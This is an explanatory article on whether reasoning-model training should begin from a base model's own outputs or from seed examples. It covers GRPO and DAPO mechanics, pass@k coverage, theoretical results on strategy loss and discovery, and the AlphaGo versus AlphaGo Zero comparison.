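# Starting reasoning training from a model's own outputs or from human-written examples

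## The two starts and the training loop behind them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. Developers first train a network to predict text. They then give it problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and adjust it to make attempts like the correct ones more likely. Some developers go straight from the first stage to the second. Others add a short stage in between, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions written by people or other models. Researchers disagree about what the model retains from this stage and whether the imitation helps or hinders the training that follows.

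### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, it learns from trillions of tokens to give a high probability to whichever token comes next. The result is a *base model*. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) notes that this objective weights every token equally, whatever its quality, and that it trains a model to continue text like its training text rather than to follow instructions. Given a mathematics question, a base model may answer it, or may write another question as if continuing a worksheet.

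Whether a base model tries to answer a question depends a good deal on the text around it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response attempted an answer. When given only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered least often, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time. The DeepSeek and Llama models answered more often when the question was placed in a template, a fixed text describing an assistant that reasons before it replies. Scores can also vary widely with the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% over five mathematics benchmarks with the question alone and 0.0% with DeepSeek's template. Some of the apparent gain in reasoning from later training can therefore be the recovery of performance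 lost to an unsuitable prompt.

A model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes before its answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can use the chain as scratch paper.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) shows the model a question with a complete solution and raises the probability of each token in that solution. It doesn't check whether the steps are correct, so it trains the model to reproduce an algebra mistake just as much as the insight that solves the problem.

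*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* starts from the model's own attempts. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, replaced the usual reward model (a second network that predicts what people would prefer) with a function that checks the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gave a mathematics answer a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise, and ran programs against hidden tests. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. This kind of check covers only the final answer, so muddled reasoning that reaches the right number earns full reward.

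*DeepSeekMath* (2024) and the survey by Wang and colleagues write SFT and reinforcement learning as the same rule, which raises the log-probability of each token in a text, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT the text comes from a fixed collection and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning the text comes from the model, and the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative. The start matters because SFT can make a solution likely even if the model would practically never have written it, while reinforcement learning can only work with the model's latest attempts. Small shifts do add up, and *DeepSeek-R1* notes that over thousands of steps a model can move far from where it began.

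### One self-training round, step by step

The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense by comparing several answers to the same question with one another. A round goes like this:

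1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, sampling at random so that they differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 16.
2. A program scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the answer's *advantage*.
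5. It updates the model, raising the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowering it for answers with a negative one. Every token in an answer carries the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct answer gets as much credit as the decisive step.

If one answer in a group of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each of the other three. These average 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.433.

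| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| B | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The scale of the rewards doesn't affect the advantages, so *DAPO*, which scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0, would produce the same four values. The advantages depend on how rare correct answers are within the group. If a fraction p of the answers is correct, each correct one gets √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). A single correct answer in a group of 16 gets +3.87, while each of 15 correct answers in such a group gets +0.26.

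Liu and colleagues consider dividing by the standard deviation a defect because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. They also object to GRPO's averaging over the length of each answer, which penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. Their variant drops both divisions and would leave +0.75 and −0.25 in the example. The length bias matters for interpreting other results, since many observers took the growing length of answers during training as a sign of deepening thought.

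Now suppose all four answers are wrong. Every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so all four advantages are zero. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations commonly add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The full GRPO formula also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. This penalty may still change the weights slightly, but it doesn't teach the model how to solve the problem. The advantages are also zero when all four answers are correct. *DAPO* discards both kinds of group and keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with both correct and incorrect answers. Adding this step, the last of several changes, raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%.

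If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1−p)^G. With 16 attempts, that happens 19% of the time at p = 10%, 85% of the time at p = 1%, and 98% of the time at p = 0.1%. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called *pass@k*. Researchers use it to gauge how much material a starting model offers for training. By this measure, Liu and colleagues found that all the base models they tested produced enough correct answers to MATH questions for reinforcement learning to build on.

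The clearest argument for giving a model examples first concerns hard questions. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, sampled each training question 16 times to find those with no successes. It then taught the model worked reasoning on hard questions before reinforcement learning began, so that the groups of sampled answers to those questions would contain some variation from the first step. The argument is weaker if practice on easier questions raises the success rate on hard ones without any examples, which has to be measured case by case.

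Simpler self-training loops keep the correct attempts and run SFT on them. If no attempt at a question is correct, that question provides no training data. The early method STaR addresses this by giving the model the right answer as a hint and training it on the reasoning it writes to reach that answer.

Even when the model produces a rare success, GRPO limits how much one update can reinforce it. Once a token's probability has grown by a set proportion, commonly 20%, clipping removes the incentive to increase it further in that round. *DAPO* gives the example of a token with probability 0.01, which can rise to only about 0.012, while a token at 0.9 is unconstrained because its limit of 1.08 exceeds 1. Unusual moves therefore become more likely slowly, while habitual ones can quickly become entrenched. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28% for this reason and saw more varied answers. SFT has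 no such limit, so worked examples can quickly make an unfamiliar move common, but they can just as quickly make one particular move dominant.

### Cold starts, warm starts and a phrase with two meanings

A *cold start* is self-training that begins directly from the base model. When the self-training is reinforcement learning, researchers often call this *zero RL*, after the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A *warm start* is self-training that begins after the model has learned to imitate worked solutions, called *seed examples*.

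Much of the literature uses "cold start" in the opposite sense, for training that begins with SFT. *DeepSeek-R1* calls its few thousand seed examples "cold-start data". The phrase probably began as shorthand for data that prevent a cold start, because the paper says the examples were meant to avoid an "early unstable cold start phase" in training from the base model. Others then applied it to the whole imitation stage. In *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), the "Cold Start" section describes SFT on a small set of mathematics examples, and *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* considers how long the "SFT cold-start phase" should last. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) contrasts "pure RL" with "cold-start RL", which includes the warm-up. The RLHF Book lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* uses both terms for this stage, saying that DeepSeek-R1-Zero had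 no "SFT warm-start" and that DeepSeek-R1 had a "cold-start SFT".

Other papers use "cold start" in its ordinary sense. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision* (2026), on detecting hateful memes, uses "cold-start" only for GRPO without any SFT beforehand. *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025), on search at a Chinese social platform, reports that reinforcement learning "from a cold start" gave unstable reasoning and that an SFT warm-up remedied this. A claim that a cold start improves results can therefore mean either that SFT before reinforcement learning helps or that skipping it helps, and only the paper's description of its method shows which is meant.

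The word "base" can also mislead. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls some of its runs "RL-from-base" although they start from Qwen2.5 Instruct models, which Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. *ReToolSQL* likewise refers to an instruction-tuned base model. Runs like these skip one particular set of reasoning examples, but they don't test starting without examples.

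### Who wrote the seed examples

Seed examples differ in authorship, and claims about "human examples" often rest on text that no human composed.

*Human-written* seeds are solutions that a person worked out and wrote down, such as textbook answers or an annotator's explanation. People usually write these for other people after finding the solution, and leave out the failed attempts.

*Human-edited* seeds begin as model output that people then revise. The best-known are DeepSeek-R1's. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek sampled several reasoning traces per question from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some traces in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then imitated those rewrites to produce more, so much of the final wording also came from a model, and people checked the results.

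For *model-written* seeds, people write only the prompt and the filter. For the Xiaohongshu search system, developers prompted advanced language models to write reasoning in three steps and kept a trace only if its final label matched the known one. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on electronic health records, found that a small number of examples, including model-generated ones, was enough for the warm-up. Model-written seeds are not always described as such. The "expert data" in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* came from existing reasoning datasets into which GPT-4o had inserted a few steps of noise followed by a restart.

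Which model wrote the examples also matters. Training on another model's reasoning, called *distillation*, can give the learner knowledge and habits it lacked. Training on the learner's own output adds nothing from outside except the choice of which outputs to keep. Yet *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* found that a short warm-up on self-sampled reasoning still improved on reinforcement learning alone. A benefit or harm from warming up therefore doesn't prove that human guidance caused it. If training on seed examples written by GPT-4o narrows what a model tries, the cause may be GPT-4o's habits, the small number of examples, or too many passes over them.

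### Four things that "human bias" can mean

People who worry that examples will pass on human bias may mean any of four things, which can occur separately and need different measurements.

The most visible difference is in style and voice. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while DeepSeek-R1, after training on its seed examples, more often wrote "I". This change need not affect the mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek wanted the first-person style because users find such reasoning more intuitive and engaging. The company also acknowledged that the style may invite unwarranted trust, and that it reflects DeepSeek's engineering more than any human-like intelligence.

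The seeds can also bias the model's choice of strategy. If they all solve geometry problems with coordinates, the model may seldom try a construction, even where a construction is shorter. DeepSeek's hypothesis that human reasoning patterns limit exploration concerns this kind of bias. Testing it requires comparing the methods a model uses, or the problems it can solve in many attempts, because accuracy on a single attempt can rise while the range of methods shrinks.

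Human solutions also leave things out. The supplement to the journal version of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), argues that human responses are imperfect targets because they often lack explicit reflection and verification. Mathematicians, for example, rarely publish the rough work they use to check a result, so a model that imitates their published solutions learns to write without checking. Because this flaw is in the written record of human reasoning, it could disappear if people wrote down more of their reasoning.

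Finally, "bias" can mean a systematic error of judgment, as in psychology, such as leaning on the first number one hears or seeking evidence for what one already believes. *DeepSeek-R1* lists "cognitive biases" among the drawbacks of relying on human reasoning traces. These errors are harder to find in mathematics with checkable answers, because the reward penalizes most of them directly. They can persist more easily in forecasting, medical judgment or moral advice, where a program can seldom confirm the answer.

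### Human influence before either start

A cold start removes the seed examples, but the model has still been pretrained on text written mostly by people. *DeepSeek-R1* states that DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, with a substantial amount of mathematics and code and no deliberately added synthetic data. The company credits this material with giving the model plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Liu and colleagues found that even before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote phrases like "wait" and "let's try again" when working on MATH questions. Because reinforcement learning could build on this existing self-correction, its growth during a cold start is weak evidence that the model invented it.

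The mixture also includes machine-written text. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Its growth rates imply a share near 11% in January 2025, just after DeepSeek-V3 came out. These are shares of pages, and developers filter and reweight what they collect, so the figures give only a rough idea of how much machine-written text any model was trained on. Still, they suggest that newer base models pick up more of older models' habits before developers choose how to start reasoning training.

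Some developers deliberately add worked problems to pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly published family of models, describes training on 5.9 trillion tokens of natural text, then on another 100 billion that include substantial task data for mathematics, code and instruction following. The resulting model is still called a base model. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining also drew on question-and-answer data from chat models, and Liu and colleagues warn that such models may behave as if they had already been through SFT. Starting from such a model's own outputs therefore doesn't fully avoid the influence of worked examples. With either start, people also choose the practice problems, write the template and decide what the checker accepts.

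Comparing the two starts can thus isolate only what the seed examples add to a model already trained on human text. The evidence needs to show what each start brings into the model's behaviour, and in which of the four senses. It also needs to show when seeds keep the model from finding solutions it would have found alone, when they lead it to solutions it would never have sampled, and whether further rounds of self-training correct a poor start or entrench it.

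## Theory: what a model can discover from a given start

Theorists treat a model as a probability distribution over the answers it might write, and training as moving probability from some answers to others. With a little algebra, they can predict when seed examples will cause the model to lose or gain a solution.

### How imitation drains strategies it never shows

For one type of question, let π(s) be the probability that a model picks strategy s, and q(s) the fraction of seed examples that use it. SFT raises the average log-probability of the strategies in the examples, Σ q(s)·log π(s). Because the probabilities must add up to 1, this average is highest when π(s) = q(s) for every strategy. A strategy missing from the examples has q(s) = 0, so SFT's target for π(s) is zero even if no example shows the strategy failing.

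A network gives each option a score, z(s), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The slope of the average log-probability with respect to z(s) is q(s) − π(s). For a strategy missing from the examples, q(s) is zero and the slope is −π(s), so its score falls in proportion to how often the model uses it. The score of an already rare strategy hardly moves, but its probability still shrinks because the scores of the imitated strategies rise and enlarge the total. The probability never reaches zero, but repeated passes over a small set of examples bring it closer.

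In a language model, the choice of strategy often depends on a few tokens, such as the point in a geometry solution where the next phrase either sets up coordinates or draws an extra line. Making one continuation more likely there makes the other less likely. Training on examples of both strategies can keep either from being suppressed. If half the examples use each strategy, the training target is to use each 50% of the time, even if the base model used one of them only once in a hundred attempts.

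### Where reward training settles

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the start. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, write the goal as maximizing

J(π) − β·KL(π‖π₀)

Here J(π) is the average reward and π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's own answers, and it is zero when the trained model is identical to π₀. β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from π₀.

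For a single question, the quantity to maximize is the sum over answers y of π(y)·[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y))]. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so the derivative has the same value, λ, for every answer:

r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β = λ

Solving for π(y) and collecting the constants gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(r/β)

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. So an answer or strategy that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

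Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, analyze the case where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) If the start is correct with probability c, the optimum is correct with probability e^(1/β)·c / (1 − c + e^(1/β)·c). The probability of every correct answer rises by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change, and pass@k can't fall at any k. If training does make a model worse at large k, the cause must be something the formula leaves out.

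The formula also ignores sampling, because it assumes that training accounts for the reward of every possible answer. With β = 0.1, it would raise the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to about 2%. In a real run with 16 samples per question, only 0.0016% of groups would include that answer, so training would almost never reward it. Wu and colleagues point out that softmax gives every answer a nonzero probability. In practice, "zero" means too rare to sample, and how rare that is depends on the computing budget.

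Sampling also explains how reward training can make a model lose strategies, much as imitation does. *AGPO* (2026) reports an analysis by Zhu and colleagues, who split the training signal into reinforcement of correct samples and suppression of wrong ones. Reinforcing a sampled correct path takes probability from every other path, including correct ones the model hasn't sampled. An update therefore raises the probability of only the correct answers that were sampled, when ideally it would raise that of all correct answers.

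The penalty constrains the model less than it appears to, because the reference model can be reset during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on prolonged training, describes doing this periodically. If each of m periods reached its optimum, the factors would compound to exp(m·r/β), so a long run could end up very far from the original start.

### The price of seeding on the weaker strategy

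Suppose strategy A succeeds 50% of the time and strategy B 90%. The base model uses A in 70% of its attempts and B in 1%, and the rest fail. A developer then starts the model's training with examples of A alone.

| | Base model | After seeding on A |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts using A | 70% | 99% |
| Attempts using B | 1% | 0.01% |
| First-attempt accuracy | 36% | 50% |
| Chance that B appears in 16 samples | 15% | 0.16% |
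| Time for B to draw level with A | 10.6 units | 23 units |

The seeding looks like a success, since accuracy rises by 14 points. But it has also made the better strategy a hundred times rarer.

The last row follows from the formula for the optimum. A model can choose a strategy but can't choose to execute it without error, so each strategy's success rate serves as its reward. With time t in place of 1/β, the odds of B against A grow as exp(0.4t), where 0.4 is the gap between the two success rates. Starting from odds of 1 to 70, B becomes as likely as A after ln(70)/0.4, or about 10.6, units of time. Starting from odds of 1 to 9,900, it takes ln(9,900)/0.4, or about 23. In this model, seeding delays the discovery of B but doesn't prevent it, and a hundredfold drop in B's starting frequency only roughly doubles the time this takes.

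That is close to a best case. In plain gradient ascent, a strategy's score changes in proportion to how often the model samples it, so the model also learns a rare strategy slowly. With only A and B available, the same starting odds then give waits of about 98 and 12,400 units. The second wait is more than a hundred times longer, and no training run is extended that much to make up for its seed examples.

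Large batches partly offset this. In a batch of 1,000 questions with 16 samples each, B appears in about 149 groups from the base model and in one or two from the seeded model. If what the model learns about B on one question carries over to others, those few appearances can be enough for training to start making B more common.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, ran an experiment close to this example. They used arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers renamed as arbitrary symbols, so that the model couldn't rely on familiar sums. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations; others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A solver could work forward through the operations, which suits the former kind, or backward from the result, which suits the latter. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048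 synthetic solutions that used forward reasoning, backward reasoning or an even mixture. They then ran GRPO on longer problems, with these results:

| Strategies in the seed examples | Accuracy after seeding | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The forward-only model led by 10 points when reinforcement learning began and trailed by 37 when it ended, so a developer who chose among these three starts by their accuracy after seeding would have picked the wrong one. The mixed model learned within about 40 steps to match the strategy to the problem. The single-strategy models improved, where they had room to, on problems that suited their strategy, and made no progress on the rest. Reinforcement learning didn't produce the missing strategy in either of them. The design favours this outcome,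 because training ran for 20 passes over the seeds and the unfamiliar symbols left little pretrained skill to fall back on. The experiment also had no run without seeds.

### When a seed supplies the first success

In the opposite case, the base model almost never solves the problem. At a success rate of 0.001%, 16 samples contain a success 0.016% of the time, and the first success takes 100,000 attempts on average. If seed examples raise the rate to 5%, 16 samples contain a success 56% of the time, and the first success takes 20 attempts on average. Seed examples are then useful even if the strategy they teach is clumsy. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes that the problems that most need new reasoning patterns are the ones that give reward training nothing to learn from. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based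 LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal result by Davis and Recht that no algorithm in this family makes progress if the base model can't produce any correct answer.

Foster and colleagues give a general measure of how poor a start is, the *coverage coefficient*. It is the largest value of π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x), the ratio of an answer's probability under the optimum to its probability under the start. This is roughly the number of samples needed from the start to get a high-reward answer. If the hard problem above has a single correct answer and the optimum nearly always gives it, the seed cuts the coefficient from about 100,000 to 20. In the example with A and B, if the optimum always uses B, seeding on A raises the coefficient from 100 to 10,000.

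Their main theorem says that an algorithm must sample from the model at least on the order of

min{C, exp(R/β)}

times, where C is the coverage coefficient and R is the largest possible reward. The only escape is to check a sizeable share of all possible answers. The proof hides one good answer that the start rarely produces. An algorithm can draw about C samples until the answer appears, or it can search the model's settings blindly, which takes exponentially long in the number of features the model uses.

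The theorem's limit applies to computation, not to the number of reward checks. Even from a start with poor coverage, an algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative answers can succeed with few checks. That would help most where each check needs an expert or an experiment. In mathematics and programming, checking is easy and generating the attempts takes most of the computing, so a poor start adds to the largest part of the work. However, the theorem describes a worst case and assumes a simplified model in which training changes only how a fixed set of features combine. In a real network, easier problems may give clues to the hidden answer.

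### Measuring coverage with pass@k

To find out whether training has widened or narrowed what a model can solve, researchers compare pass@k before and after. Generating exactly k answers and noting whether any is correct gives a noisy estimate. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, use a steadier method from earlier work on code generation. They generate n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

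pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 0.5. The researchers then average over problems. When k equals n, the estimate for each problem is simply 1 or 0, so the far end of a pass@k curve, where much of the dispute lies, is also its noisiest part.

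A model can score higher than another at small k and lower at large k. Suppose there are 100 problems. A sharp model solves 60 of them with 90% reliability and never solves the other 40, while a broad model solves 90 with 30% reliability and never solves the other 10.

| k | Sharp model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 68.4% |
| 64 | 60.0% | 90.0% |

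The sharp model is better for a user who wants one answer, but the broad model may be a better start for further training because it can produce a correct attempt on 30 more problems.

### Discovery or sharpening

Yue and colleagues found this crossing throughout their comparisons. They tested base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, and versions of them trained by zero RL, on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at k = 128. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at sampling solutions it could already produce and doesn't give it new ones.

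They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tracked its scores on held-out competition problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps raised first-attempt accuracy by 15 points and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by only 3 points and lowered coverage by more than 4. Training therefore did narrow coverage here, but only modestly, and mostly after the largest gains in accuracy.

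Some of the other evidence is more limited. A trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, and its base model solved all 19 and four more. But Yue and colleagues used only two problems to test whether the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result. It examined 29 school-level problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed when it always chose the most likely next token, but solved after reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts, the base model solved all 29. Short training mostly taught the model to format its answers, but a much longer run also modestly improved its reasoning.

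One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. On that measure, reinforcement learning helps at every number of attempts (k). Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read solutions by hand. Among the 25 hardest school-level problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one sound chain of thought. They also saw base models overtake the trained models at high k in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Guessing probably explains some, but not all, of the base models' gains at high k.

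The best-known reply came from ProRL (2025), which trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual. According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, ProRL argued that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the starting model fails even under extensive sampling. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested this by comparing the later ProRL model with its starting model on each question, giving both the same number of attempts (1,024 to 16,384, depending on the task). Across 3,404 questions, the later ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved.

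Results vary by task. On one graph-colouring puzzle, the starting model scored 0% at k = 1 and ProRL 88%. At k = 4,096 the starting model reached 90% and ProRL 100%, so most of ProRL's gain at k = 1 came from solving more reliably what the starting model could already solve. On a planning task called boxnet, ProRL still led by 49% to 35% at 16,384 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% at k = 1 but trailed by 30% to 40% at k = 1,024. Wu and colleagues had to adapt their answer checker before comparing the models, because it often rejected the starting model's correct answers over their format. Otherwise, the comparison would have counted better formatting as discovery. No number of failures proves that a model can't solve a problem. After 8,192 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.037%.

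ProRL began from a distilled model, which had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, whereas the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested began without seed examples. Coverage shrank in both cases, so seed examples can't be the only cause. The KL-penalized optimum doesn't require shrinkage either, and Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, removed the shrinkage by adding a reward for unusual answers. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) treats shrinkage and expansion as two stages of one process. If so, which one a study finds depends partly on when the run stops. Wu and colleagues did see coverage on two benchmarks rise above its starting level during training and then fall below it.

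Imitation can also widen coverage. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same large set of mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with DAPO. On Minerva, DAPO led by 41% to 36% at k = 1, but SFT led by 67% to 55% at k = 256. Across six benchmarks, SFT had no net loss of coverage on any, while DAPO had a net loss on four. This fits the derivation, since imitation lowers the probability only of solutions that the examples leave out, and a large collection of solutions leaves out less than a small set built around one method.

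### Building new solutions from old parts

A long solution consists of many steps, although most of this argument treats it as a single item that the starting model either can or can't produce. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) shows how much the success rate of each step matters. If each of ten steps succeeds half the time, the whole chain succeeds about 0.1% of the time, and fewer than 2% of groups of 16 samples contain a success. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the chain succeeds 35% of the time, even though the model has never practised on the full problem.

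Abdulsalam and colleagues observed something similar in a puzzle where a program could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch on strings of letters and rules such as "replace dff with b". During pretraining it saw only single-rule moves. During reinforcement learning it had to reduce a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens, and solutions to the harder problems wouldn't fit if they applied one rule at a time. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts by using valid shortcuts, absent from the pretraining data, that merged several rules into one move.

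A simpler loop that fine-tunes the model on its own correct attempts improved faster than GRPO at first and then stalled. It trained the model to copy successful attempts whole, including any invalid moves they contained, so a model's own successes can also be flawed seed examples. GRPO, by contrast, also lowered the probability of moves that were common in failed attempts.

The team then gave Qwen3-4B a warm start on logic circuits, using seed examples that removed one gate at a time and never showed a shortcut. The seeded model rarely solved the problems that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four rising levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. On seven of nine test circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required. The model therefore learned a strategy missing from the seeds, but the problems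 were hard because of a limit on length. The result shows that a model can learn to compress a method it already has, not that it can find an unrelated one.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result when they chained several of their arithmetic problems together. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts if the seed examples included two-part chains, but it brought no improvement if they covered only separate problems, even though the model had all the component skills. Another finding by Abdulsalam and colleagues may explain the difference. In their puzzle, shortcuts emerged only when pretraining had included runs of consecutive reductions, and the same number of isolated reductions didn't help. On this evidence, the model's starting point must include some practice at joining steps, but the seed examples don't have to contain the final strategy.

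These results also show that the race between A and B is wrong to treat the strategies as separate entries with fixed success rates. In a network they share parameters, so practising A may improve the algebra that B also needs, or strengthen opening phrases that lead away from B. Success rates also change during training. If training raises A from 50% to 90%, B no longer has an advantage and may never catch up. And if B needs skills the model lacks, it can look worse than A until the model learns them.

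*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that this last problem can be permanent. In one of its constructions, reinforcement learning succeeds if the base model picks the correct sub-task often enough at the start, and otherwise converges on a poor solution. Suppose the correct first move leads to three more steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. That route succeeds 12.5% of the time. A flawed shortcut that reaches the right answer 20% of the time earns more reward, so training strengthens it. If the model could already do each step 80% of the time, the correct route would succeed 51% of the time and earn more reward than the shortcut. More training from the weaker start only reinforces the shortcut, but seed examples that teach the three steps could reverse the outcome.

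## Game-playing systems trained with and without human games

Much of the case for starting without human examples comes from the board game Go. Between 2015 and 2017, DeepMind built several versions of its Go program AlphaGo, at first using human games, and the final version, trained without them, was the strongest. Later work on StarCraft and Diplomacy produced different results, which help show when the lesson from Go applies.

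### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The first AlphaGo learned to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then played against itself and learned from the results (Quanta Magazine, 2017). One neural network gave each possible move a probability, and another estimated who would win from a given position. A tree search used both to look ahead, mostly along the most likely moves. This program beat the European champion in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

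AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and played random moves. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described its training loop:

1. In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulated lines of play, guided by its current network. Some random noise ensures that it may try moves the network rates poorly.
2. It chooses a move according to how often the simulations visited each one.
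3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict both the search's preferences and the winner, and the new network guides the next searches.

The search uses the network to look ahead and usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so the network can keep improving by imitating those moves. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

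That score doesn't isolate the effect of human games, because the two programs also had different networks. When Silver and colleagues compared network designs on identical data, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and using one network instead of two added about 600 more. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The final AlphaGo Zero, which was larger and trained for 40 days, was rated 1,446 points above the version that beat Lee, so better design could account for much of the gap.

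For a fairer test, they trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict moves in amateur games. They then compared it with the self-play network on professional games, which neither had trained on.

| | Trained on human moves | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 3 days |
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |
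| Playing strength | Higher at first | Higher within 24 hours |

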